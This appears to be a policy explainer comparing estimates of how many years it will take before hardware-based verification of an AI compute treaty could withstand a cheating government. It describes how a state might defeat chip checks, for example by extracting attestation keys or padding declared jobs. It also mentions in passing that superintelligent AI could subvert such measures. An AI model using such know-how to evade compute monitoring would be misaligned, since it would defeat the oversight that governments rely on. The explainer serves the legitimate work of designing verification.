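# How many years until an AI compute treaty could be verified against a state that cheats

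## The agreement to be verified and the state that might cheat

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Most recent proposals for how governments might verify limits on artificial intelligence begin with compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad, while chips are physical objects that a government can count. It adds that a few companies make the best chips and that a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of them.

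The hard case for verification is a government that signs an agreement and then secretly tampers with its own chips. Published estimates of how many years it will be before verification could withstand such a government range from one or two to ten or more. Judging these estimates requires knowing what the agreement forbids and how hard the government will try to cheat.

### A reference agreement

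In the simple agreement considered here, two rival states ban training runs above a set amount of compute, unless the state that wants the run declares it and lets the other monitor it. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a similar threshold in the United States by requiring developers to report any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

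The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the monitored state is the government whose chips it checks. Here each government is both, so each wants checks that are strong enough to catch a cheating rival but unintrusive enough to accept in its own data centres.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose a compute limit as one of their test cases because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk and because such a limit makes the verification problem easy to break into parts. They add that later agreements may also have to cover what happens to a model after its main training run and how its owners use it. Whether a compute limit would make anyone safer is a separate question from whether a rival could verify it.

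No AI compute treaty exists as of December 2026, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced negotiations on one. In September the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The presidents are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

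### What the verifier must check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet formally peer-reviewed, divides verification into two parts, covering declared and undeclared uses of compute. For the reference agreement, this means three checks.

The verifier must first confirm that the state has declared its chip use truthfully. Suppose the state declares that 20,000 of its chips spent two months on several small training runs, each under the limit. The verifier needs evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared models. It can rerun random samples of the work on a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides accept as secure. It can also compare the declaration with recordings from a network tap, a device outside the chips that records the data passing between them.

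Known data centres must also have no unaccounted chip time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If honest, checked work accounts for 7 million of them, the verifier must satisfy itself that the remaining 200,000 are too few for a banned run. A cheating state would pad its honest jobs, for example by declaring two million chip-hours for work that efficient code could finish in one million. Baker and colleagues therefore include the problem of estimating how much compute a given job should need among the unsolved research problems.

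The last check is that no chips are hidden. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and only a small fraction of them are likely to house such chips. Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, makes hidden chips harder to find, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of them. If this check fails, the other two are not enough, because even perfect accounts of the declared chips do not cover undeclared ones.

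Inspectors with unlimited access to code, data and staff could verify much of this directly. Neither rival would grant that access, because its code and finished models are among the secrets it most wants to keep from the other. Most proposals therefore rely on hardware that could confirm a few agreed facts and keep the rest private.

### Evidence from the chip, and the key behind it

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The maker can update it after sale, as home router makers do. Because firmware runs before any other software, it is the natural place to put a rule about what the chip may do.

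Attestation is a signed message in which a chip proves its identity and what software it runs. The chip in a bank card does something close to this when it convinces a shop's terminal that the card is genuine, using a secret number that never leaves the card. For an AI chip the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and vouches for a matching public key, which anyone may see.
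2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that an old answer is useless.
3. The chip combines that number with a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the result with its secret key.
4. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature is valid, and compares the fingerprint with the software that the two states agreed on.

The scheme depends on keeping the key secret. Someone who copies the key out of the chip can produce signatures identical to real ones. An ordinary computer could then answer every query on the chip's behalf and report the approved software while the chip worked on a banned run. No mathematical check would expose the fraud. Scher and Thiergart identify the same weakness in schemes that use attestation to report a chip's location, because another machine with the key can pose as the chip and give a false location. Nvidia's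 H100, a widely used AI chip, has such a key. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably insecure against the best state attackers, because the chips did not appear to have been tested extremely rigorously.

Confidential computing is a chip feature that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what is running. A monitored state could use it to show that agreed code ran, without handing over the data the code processed.

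An operating licence controls a chip's use, which goes beyond providing evidence of it. The licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops working, like a software subscription that locks the program when payment lapses. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each licence carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, so the owner can't reuse old licences. Each licence also names one particular chip, so the owner can't copy it to others. An attacker would then target the remaining parts, such as the meter that counts how much work the chip has done under its current licence.

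A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, uses a secure processor, placed next to the AI chip in a protected enclosure, to check or limit what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the aim as verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. The device is like a lorry's tachograph, the sealed unit that records driving hours, if the tachograph could also stop the engine. Baker and colleagues also apply the name to some network taps, so two estimates for "FlexHEG" may concern different devices.

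Some of these devices suit a retrofit, which means adding verification hardware to chips already made or installed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a retrofit system for this kind of agreement between rival states.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

If a verification measure relies on a chip or box in the monitored state's hands, someone could open the device and interfere with it. Tamper-evident hardware leaves a trace of interference that an inspector can find, but it doesn't prevent the interference and is of little use without inspections.

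Tamper-proof hardware resists interference, or disables the chip if it detects tampering, so that no inspector is needed. Some cash boxes work this way, staining the banknotes with dye when a robber forces them open. For AI chips, O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures with a mesh of sensors that would erase the chip's keys after a breach, and a thin reactive layer that would burn out the circuits. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, and call anything weaker "tamper-resistant". By that definition, a box that is tamper-proof against a company may be only tamper-resistant against a government.

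### A government as the attacker

Ordinary chip security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but under a compute treaty the owner is the suspect. The monitored state keeps the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers can examine and tamper with them for as long as they like. O'Gara and colleagues note that the tools for such work are becoming cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion beams that can alter them after manufacture. Chip security is adversary-robust only if it stays reliable when a well-funded government with physical access to the chips tries to defeat it.

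Scher and Thiergart describe this threat most fully. They consider the most advanced state attackers, with physical access to the chips, working for a government that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating the verification. They also warn against inferring a state's limits from how companies train models today, because a government trying to escape detection may accept methods that companies avoid as too expensive.

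Scher and Thiergart expect that a state might also try to have a backdoor, a concealed way past a chip's protections, built in during production. American firms design many of the leading AI chips, so China has reason to ask whether Washington had backdoors put in them. China is also building up its own chip industry, and Bessent attributed its low orders for Nvidia's H200 to that effort, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American verifier would therefore have to trust or test chips from firms under Beijing's authority.

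Designers can look for such weaknesses by hiring a red team, a group of experts who attack a system before an enemy does. Governments can also speed up the work with a crash programme, which gives development emergency funding, staff and political priority, as happened with the Covid-19 vaccines.

### How much harder cheating should become

Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation "by multiple orders of magnitude", rather than to provide perfect security. Their example is a banned training run that takes more than 100 times as long, so a three-month run would take over 25 years.

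The example can be restated as a limit on the share of a state's chip time that goes unaccounted for. If the banned run would have used all of the state's AI chips, and speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a hundredfold delay requires that share to stay below 1 per cent. If the run would have needed only a tenth of the chips, the share must stay below 0.1 per cent, so the test becomes stricter as a state's stock of chips grows. It also becomes stricter as algorithms improve, because a new method that cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth also cuts a hundredfold delay in reaching that ability to tenfold.

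Scher and Thiergart do not derive the figure of 100, and they say that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination. Suppose that accounting leaves a cheating state with a tenth of the chips it wants, and that restricting the connections between those chips cuts their training speed to a tenth. Together the two measures reach the target, though neither comes near it alone. An expert who expects several measures to work at once can therefore accept much weaker hardware than one who relies on a single device.

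### Three kinds of adversary

A second way to set the standard is by how much the attacker minds getting caught. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report on building governance functions into AI chips. The report distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues later adopted.

| Setting | The attacker | Protection that fits |
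| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to discovery | Existing security features and firmware updates |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and is indifferent to discovery | Tamper-proof hardware that disables the chip |

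CNAS says that tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, and that tamper-proofing would reduce the need for inspections. The rest of the last column is an inference from what each attacker fears. A tamper-evident seal deters an attacker that fears being caught by an inspector, but not one that has already decided to leave the agreement.

The reference agreement looks at first like the covert setting, because a state that cheats on a treaty usually wants the other side to go on obeying it and so has to stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on this with a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the loss from exposure would be ten times the gain from the banned run, any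 chance of detection above one in ten should deter the state. Tampering with more chips also raises the chance of detection. If each chip tampered with carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of discovery, a state that tampers with 5,000 chips has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping notice. That holds only if the risks are independent, and it would fail if a single undetectable method worked on every chip.

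The covert label understates the problem in another respect. On CNAS's scale, attackers who spend more also care less about being discovered, but the government that Scher and Thiergart describe would spend as much as an open attacker while trying to stay hidden. Tamper-evident seals would therefore have to withstand a forger with billions of dollars. The state may also stop caring about exposure while the treaty is in force, if its leaders come to believe that one large training run would give them a decisive advantage. Seals and inspections would then no longer deter it and would only reveal the cheating to its rival. Chips that disable themselves, or that stop working when a licence expires, would protect against this.

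## What the published estimates say and what each counts as finished

Four estimates published since 2024 range from 18 months to 12 years. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms could develop protection against tampering in 18 months to 4 years. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave 2 to 5 years for a FlexHEG device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) allowed 18 months to 4 years for research and development and another 4 years for the hardware to spread, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. A forecast in an online newsletter, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, gave 6 to 12 years from early 2026.

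CNAS's range ends when firms have developed the protection, while Ansari's and the newsletter's continue until a large share of the world's AI hardware carries it. The ranges could therefore differ even without any disagreement about how long each step takes.

### Five questions to ask of a figure

Anyone who meets a figure for AI verification can find out what it covers by asking five things:

1. Against whom would the protection hold?
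2. Which rule would it verify?
3. Which chips would carry it?
4. When does the count begin?
5. How much effort does it assume?

An accurate estimate can still be useless for a treaty between rivals if it describes protection against a weaker attacker. Scher and Thiergart estimate 1 to 3 years for operating licences that a firmware update would add to current chips. In the same entry they call these licences very unlikely to be secure against state actors, and suggest backing them up with tamper-evident measures such as security cameras, which need physical access to the site. The 1 to 3 years is therefore an estimate for a measure that the monitored state could probably defeat unless inspectors were watching.

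CNAS's range is harder to place because its summary gives 18 months to 4 years for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing together, although these protect against different attackers. The summary does not assign 18 months to chips that show signs of interference or 4 years to chips that disable themselves.

Attackers may also develop better tools during a programme that takes eight years. Scher and Thiergart warn that the methods they describe were designed for today's threats and are unlikely to withstand attempts at subversion by superintelligent AI systems. Their ranges therefore assume an attacker with roughly present-day tools and a great deal of money.

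The rule being verified determines how much the hardware has to observe. Location is one of the simpler things to check. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a secure processor and enclosure that attest to a chip's location, and about another year to mass-produce the devices and retrofit them. The processor can be slow and simple because it does little more than respond to timed signals and keep a key secure.

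A cap on training compute would require much more of the device, which would have to tell a banned run from permitted work when both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart mention several ways to do this, such as allowing only listed operations or comparing snapshots of the chip's memory with the declared records. They add that researchers still have to work out which methods to prioritize. The enclosure could therefore be finished before anyone had agreed on the test it should carry out.

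Another proposal, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets the requirement higher. It assumes that both sides are states with the most advanced cyber-offence in the world, and argues that a total, such as the compute used to train a model, is too coarse to expose covert development. The verifier would need evidence of each individual job, recorded so that the monitored state could not find a different job that produces the same record. Under the reference agreement, even a rule about only the size of a training run may therefore require detailed records of everything else.

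The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for these devices, is the most demanding. It describes hardware that would check compliance on the spot and in private, with no need for chip registries, location tracking or human inspectors. The same hardware could build a standard set of tests into any sufficiently large training run. It could also encrypt a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that they work only on other approved devices. An estimate for a device that reports its location is almost no help in predicting when this hardware would be ready.

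CNAS called enforcing American export controls an especially promising near-term use and put international agreements later. The government that enforces export controls also has authority over the firms that design the chips, so nobody has to persuade a rival government that the hardware works as claimed.

Scher and Thiergart estimate 1 to 3 years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips with stronger security, they estimate 2 to 5 years, including the time needed for those chips to make up much of the world's AI compute. CNAS's estimate covers only the development of features for data-centre chips, so if a treaty took effect at the end of that period, most chips in use would still be unprotected.

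Readers can also make a different mistake by counting from the wrong date. CNAS's range measures "involved technical effort" by leading firms, so it includes only the time they spend working. If they had begun in the month of publication, the range would have run from July 2025 to January 2028, and a reader in December 2026 might think the job nearly done. In May 2025, though, O'Gara and colleagues still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. The newsletter's author observes that chip companies have not led the work on tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing so far. If that work started in earnest in January 2027, CNAS's range would run from the middle of 2028 to the beginning of 2031.

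Scher and Thiergart's years also begin with an event, the arrival of strong political will. Read from the date of publication, their 2 to 5 years for a FlexHEG would have put the earliest one in November 2026. With no talks on a compute treaty announced, it is safer to treat the whole range as still to come, less whatever private research has already saved. The newsletter's author does give calendar dates, but expects firms to make a full effort only after governments have drafted their policies, and adds about a year for this. That moves the dates for tamper-proof hardware from 2032–2037 to 2033–2038. (Twelve years from early 2026 would strictly end in 2038 even without the extra year.)

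When people quote an estimate, the assumption they most often omit is the level of effort. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their estimates cover the time to design and implement a measure. Most of that time is technical research, because they assume governments with such will can easily organise the rest. They also rate each measure. "High" means the world basically knows how to do it. "Medium", their rating for FlexHEGs, means some innovation is necessary but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. They assume that putting a measure into practice is also easy, though it may take thousands of people.

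They call these "very optimistic assumptions", describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. The 2 to 5 years is therefore an estimate of what an emergency programme might achieve if little went wrong, and a poor guide to what will happen if governments carry on as they are.

Actual effort has been much smaller than assumed. According to the newsletter, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter also mentions support from ARIA, a British government research agency. At an illustrative $500,000 per expert per year, 200 experts for a year would cost $100 million, or 25 times the 2024 grants. The newsletter also reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but says that progress has since appeared to stall and that no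 FlexHEG projects are active.

### The estimates side by side

The table puts the five questions to the main dated figures. The second column also gives the point at which each count ends.

| Estimate | Years, and where the count ends | Against whom | Which rule | Which chips | Count begins | Effort assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years; firms have developed the protection | Three kinds of attacker, with no separate figure for each | Export controls first, treaties later | Data-centre AI chips, newly designed | When leading firms start work | Sustained work by those firms |
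| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024: FlexHEG | 2 to 5; designed and implemented | Most advanced states, with physical access | Many, including a training cap | Existing or new | When strong political will arrives | Will like that after 9/11 |
| Scher and Thiergart: secure processor and enclosure added to chips | 1 to 3; lead time for the retrofit | Most advanced states, with physical access | Many, including a training cap | Existing | When strong political will arrives | Will like that after 9/11 |
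| Scher and Thiergart: new chips with stronger security | 2 to 5; new chips are a large share of the stock | Most advanced states, with physical access | Many, including a training cap | New | When strong political will arrives | Will like that after 9/11 |
| Scher and Thiergart: licences by firmware update | 1 to 3; designed and implemented | Very unlikely to stop a state | Permission to operate | Existing | When strong political will arrives | Will like that after 9/11 |
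| Scher and Thiergart: trusted data centre | 1 to 6; designed and implemented | States that might plant a backdoor or steal secrets | Declared work matches actual work | The trusted site's own, possibly new | When strong political will arrives | Will like that after 9/11 |
| Ansari, April 2026 | 5.5 to 8; hardware is widespread | States, held to a tamper-evident standard | Treaty limits on compute | Enough chips for wide coverage | When development starts | Work by leading firms |
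| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*: tamper-proof | 6 to 12; chips at major data centres replaced | States | Regulations and treaties in general | New | Early 2026 | Substantial funding, help from chip makers |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*: tamper-evident retrofit | 3 to 8; devices fitted at major data centres | Attackers who admit occasional inspectors | Regulations and treaties in general | Existing | Early 2026 | Substantial funding, help from chip makers |

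Some of the ranges are wide mainly because they cover several designs. Scher and Thiergart give 1 to 5 years for tamper-evident chips, a category that includes video surveillance, seals and packaging. Some of these need new chips, while inspectors could apply others to chips already in place. The range for a trusted data centre is similarly wide because nobody knows whether it needs new AI chips that both sides can trust, which could take years of joint work, or whether ordinary chips would do inside layers of physical security, with staff who live on site and have little outside contact. A government can aim for the short end of such a range if it will accept intrusive arrangements, and should otherwise plan for the long end.

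The estimates differ even when they share an end point. Three of them run until new, hardened chips make up much of the world's AI compute. Scher and Thiergart give 2 to 5 years, Ansari gives 5.5 to 8, and the newsletter gives 6 to 12. Ansari's shortest total is longer than Scher and Thiergart's longest.

Most of this gap comes from installation time. Scher and Thiergart say that new chips would need more than a year to become a large part of the stock, Ansari allows 4 years, and the newsletter's author allows 3 to 5. If an emergency programme could cut Ansari's 4 years to between 1 and 2, his total would fall to 2.5 to 6 years and largely overlap with Scher and Thiergart's. The newsletter's author assumes money and cooperation but otherwise "somewhat normal circumstances", while Scher and Thiergart assume something close to a wartime mobilisation.

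None of these entries covers everything the verifier in the reference agreement has to do. For instance, hardening a chip would not show whether a declared job had been padded.

### Estimates that descend from CNAS

Ansari's 2026 figures of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for deployment both come from the CNAS report, so they are not a new estimate. He credits them to "Aarne et al.", since the report's first author is Onni Aarne. He adds a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, graded by readiness from those that operators could deploy today to those that exist only as concepts. Where his sources disagreed about readiness, he adopted the more cautious view. He places on-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, among the ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

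Ansari also applies the borrowed range more broadly than CNAS did. CNAS used it for hardware security, above all protection against tampering. Ansari uses it for three mechanisms: on-chip metering, enforcement built into the hardware, and cryptographic proof-of-training, which would show mathematically that a model came from the declared training run. Proof-of-training is a different problem from hardening a chip, and CNAS's summary gives no estimate for it. The range may be right for all three mechanisms, but the CNAS figure isn't evidence of that.

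Ansari also sets a lower standard of success than full tamper-proofing. He argues that governance hardware should aim to provide evidence of tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. An analyst who accepts this could fairly use the lower part of CNAS's range for development, but Ansari keeps the whole range.

The newsletter also uses the CNAS forecast, which it calls the best expert forecast available, but interprets it as giving a much longer figure of 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware. It subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, leaving 3 to 7, then adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips at major data centres, for a total of 6 to 12.

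CNAS's summary gives 18 months to 4 years for work that includes tamper-proofing. The range of 4 to 8 years isn't in the summary but, according to the newsletter, is from an overview in the full report, which gives separate times for a minimal and an ideal solution against each kind of attacker. The two ranges are compatible if the shorter one is for a first usable version and the longer one is for the ideal solution. They still lead to very different plans, so citing either as a CNAS estimate is adequate only if the writer says which solution it concerns.

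The 6 to 12 year forecast may also count some work twice. The newsletter's author says the overview gives the time "to implement" each solution, but then treats that as development time. If implementation in the overview already includes getting the chips into use, the forecast shouldn't add another 3 to 5 years for it, and the total falls to 3 to 7 years. This should be settled before anyone relies on the 6 to 12 years, because it would change the total more than any other adjustment in the forecast.

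The subtracted year is also open to question. The article deducts it for progress on FlexHEGs and similar projects, yet describes FlexHEG progress as stalled. The author is "quite uncertain" about the deduction because CNAS did not estimate the cost of the work and assumed that chip companies would lead it, and because little public information exists on how secure current products are. Without the deduction, the total becomes 7 to 13 years.

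Scher and Thiergart made their own judgements, so their estimates are the most independent of the four, but they built on earlier work. They cite Aarne and his co-authors on tamper-evident chips, tamper-proof chips, secure key storage and operating licences. They also cite TamperSec for the two kinds of tamper protection. TamperSec is a start-up that develops physical defences for servers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. They cite an August 2024 interim report by James Petrie and three co-authors, including Aarne, for FlexHEGs.

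Scher and Thiergart thank Petrie for discussion or feedback, along with Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp, who have also written on verification, though they note that the people they thank do not necessarily agree with them. Such overlap is normal in a young field with few specialists. But it means that the similar upper limits from CNAS (4 years) and from Scher and Thiergart (5 years) are weaker confirmation of each other than estimates from two separate teams would be.

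Averaging the four headline figures would count CNAS's opinion three times and mix the time needed to develop a chip feature with the time needed to equip the world's large data centres. The midpoints of the figures are 2.75, 3.5, 6.75 and 9 years, which average 5.5 years.

### The one-year and ten-year ends of the range

The shortest estimates for new secure hardware, one or two years, cover only the development of a single device. Scher and Thiergart say that one version of the FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. Manufacturers would then still have to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. CNAS's estimate of 18 months is also a best case for development alone. Scher and Thiergart estimate under a year for measures such as a chip registry, which rely on declarations and inspectors and need no new secure hardware.

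None of the four works gives ten years or more for developing the hardware. The longest development time is the newsletter's reading of CNAS, 8 years before the deduction. Totals of ten years or more appear only when someone adds stages together. The newsletter's author gets 12 years by adding the longest times they think possible, 7 years for development and 5 for replacement. If every value within each range were equally likely and the two stages were independent, the total would reach ten years in only a quarter of cases. Delays in the two stages are probably correlated, since a government that underfunds the research is likely to be slow in replacing chips too, and that would make long totals more common.

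The newsletter's author presents all of these as dates by which deployment is feasible, not necessarily likely, and estimates likelihood separately. The author gives about a 50 per cent chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, including hardware that firms develop mainly because governments want it. The chance falls to perhaps 15 per cent if governments have neither adopted rules that rely on such hardware nor coordinated with allies on it by then.

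For the same reason, someone who thinks the engineering would take four years can still reasonably forecast "a decade or more". Ansari's longest total is eight years, or ten if the firms wait two years before they begin.

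## How long firmware and software measures on existing chips take

Optimists expect an operating licence and a location check to come before any other technical measure, because both could run on chips that customers already own. The chip maker would write the code and owners would install it, so nobody would have to design or manufacture a new chip. Estimates that deployment would take one to three years are plausible, and Nvidia already has some of the code running. It is much less certain how long the code would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

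### A licence delivered by firmware update

Scher and Thiergart think a firmware update might add operating licences to current AI chips, with the help of secure boot, a start-up check that makes a chip refuse firmware without an approved signature. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The maker adds a licence check to the firmware, signs the new version and sends it to owners.
2. The owner installs it. From then on the chip refuses older versions, a feature called roll-back protection. Without it, the owner could simply reinstall the firmware that had no licence check.
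3. A regulator, or the other government under a treaty, signs a licence that names one chip and sets a limit in arithmetic operations or in running time.
4. The licence reaches the chip over a network or on a physical drive, so a data centre with no internet connection can use it too.
5. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the limit, and lets the chip run until it reaches that limit.
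6. The owner asks for a new licence, which the signer grants only if the owner has met the agreed conditions, such as reporting what the chip did or where it is.

Much of what firmware licences need exists in some form. CNAS noted in 2024 that some commercial hardware already works under such licences, and the H100 appears to have roll-back protection and a secret key. As the first stage of a longer programme, CNAS proposed firmware licences for chips about to be exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. The licences would enforce the terms of the export permit while engineers worked on stronger hardware.

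The two governments in the reference agreement would still have to decide how much computing each licence allows. A state that left the agreement just after renewing its licences could keep computing until they ran out, so all its licences together would have to stay within the limit on a training run. Suppose that limit is 10^26 operations and the monitored state has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, close to the H100's peak. Each licence could then cover at most 10^21 operations, which a chip at full speed uses up in about 12 days. With 10,000 chips, a licence could last about 116 days, and with a million, about 28 hours.

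The two governments would also have to agree on who signs the licences. If each signs for the other's chips, either could stop the other's AI industry by withholding signatures. Nvidia has objected to the idea even for exports. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that these would give hackers a way in. CNAS had argued the year before that licences need no secret access, since the owner knows the licence is there. That addresses the objection about secrecy but not the one about hackers, because a stolen signing key or a fault in the licensing system could affect a great many chips at once.

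For chips already in a rival's data centres, the second step also depends on that rival's consent. An exporter can install new firmware before a chip leaves the country, but the owner of a chip sold in 2023 can decline the update or install it on only some machines. To detect this, the verifier would need an on-site inspector or a trustworthy attestation.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signals

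A location check can work by timing the attestation exchange. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip the signal can travel at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

The reply time gives an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables take detours, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature, so a chip that seems to be 1,000 kilometres away may really be 400 kilometres away. The owner can slow the reply to make the chip look more distant, but someone hiding a smuggled chip needs it to look nearer than it is, which would require a reply faster than the speed of light allows. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least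 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre, so a reply in 5 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. Servers in several cities narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each of them.

A cautious verifier would allow for faster routes than fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip guarantees only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. This hardly matters when the suspect is a reseller, but a government could build a radio or laser link.

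*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared this method with satellite positioning. It found delay much less precise but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls. Its main finding was that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Scher and Thiergart also consider the timing method technically straightforward, but they estimate it would take 2 to 4 years, longer than firmware licences. Their estimate is probably longer because they ask whether the chip's secret key would survive a physical attack, while IAPS was looking for help against smuggling. Scher and Thiergart also note that the check may require the chips to be connected to the internet, which a licence delivered on a drive does not.

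Location is less useful to a treaty than to an export control. An American official enforcing export rules wants to know whether a chip sold to a Malaysian company is in China, and locating the chip to within a circle 1,000 kilometres wide is often enough to tell. The reference agreement lets China keep its chips in China, so the verifier needs to know whether a chip is in the declared data centre or in an undeclared building 50 kilometres away. That distance changes the round-trip time by half a millisecond. If the chip's response time varies by one millisecond, that alone makes the distance uncertain by 100 kilometres. The verifier would therefore want its own server inside or beside each declared site, on the monitored state's territory, and would have to protect that server from interference too.

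Even a perfect location check would not answer the main question of the reference agreement, because a chip in the right building could still be used for a banned training run.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had built a location feature and demonstrated it privately, but had not released it. Customers would be able to install it as an optional software update. It used the confidential computing functions of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, and estimated location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The company was exploring ways to support older chips. China's main cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a back door, which Nvidia denied.

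The description matches Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that Nvidia now offers to data centre operators. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The tool combines signal delay with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply.

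About a year passed between the first reports of an unreleased tool and a requirement that some customers use it. This is evidence for the short estimates, but the seller can refuse to supply its customers, and they want to keep buying. The 100,000 chips are also a small part of the millions in use.

American law may soon require a tracking mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to impose that requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him otherwise in technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond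 when reporters asked about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final text. That text was due within days and both chambers still had to pass it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

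*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post by Rehman (2026), gives the deadlines in the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill at length. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had changed the Act very little, so the dates below assume the same deadlines and enactment in December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 text | Latest date |
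| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | One year after enactment (180 days in the 2025 version) | December 2027 |
| Exporters must report suspected diversion or tampering | One year after enactment (180 days in the 2025 version) | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment (one year in the 2025 version) | December 2028 |
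| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | December 2030 |

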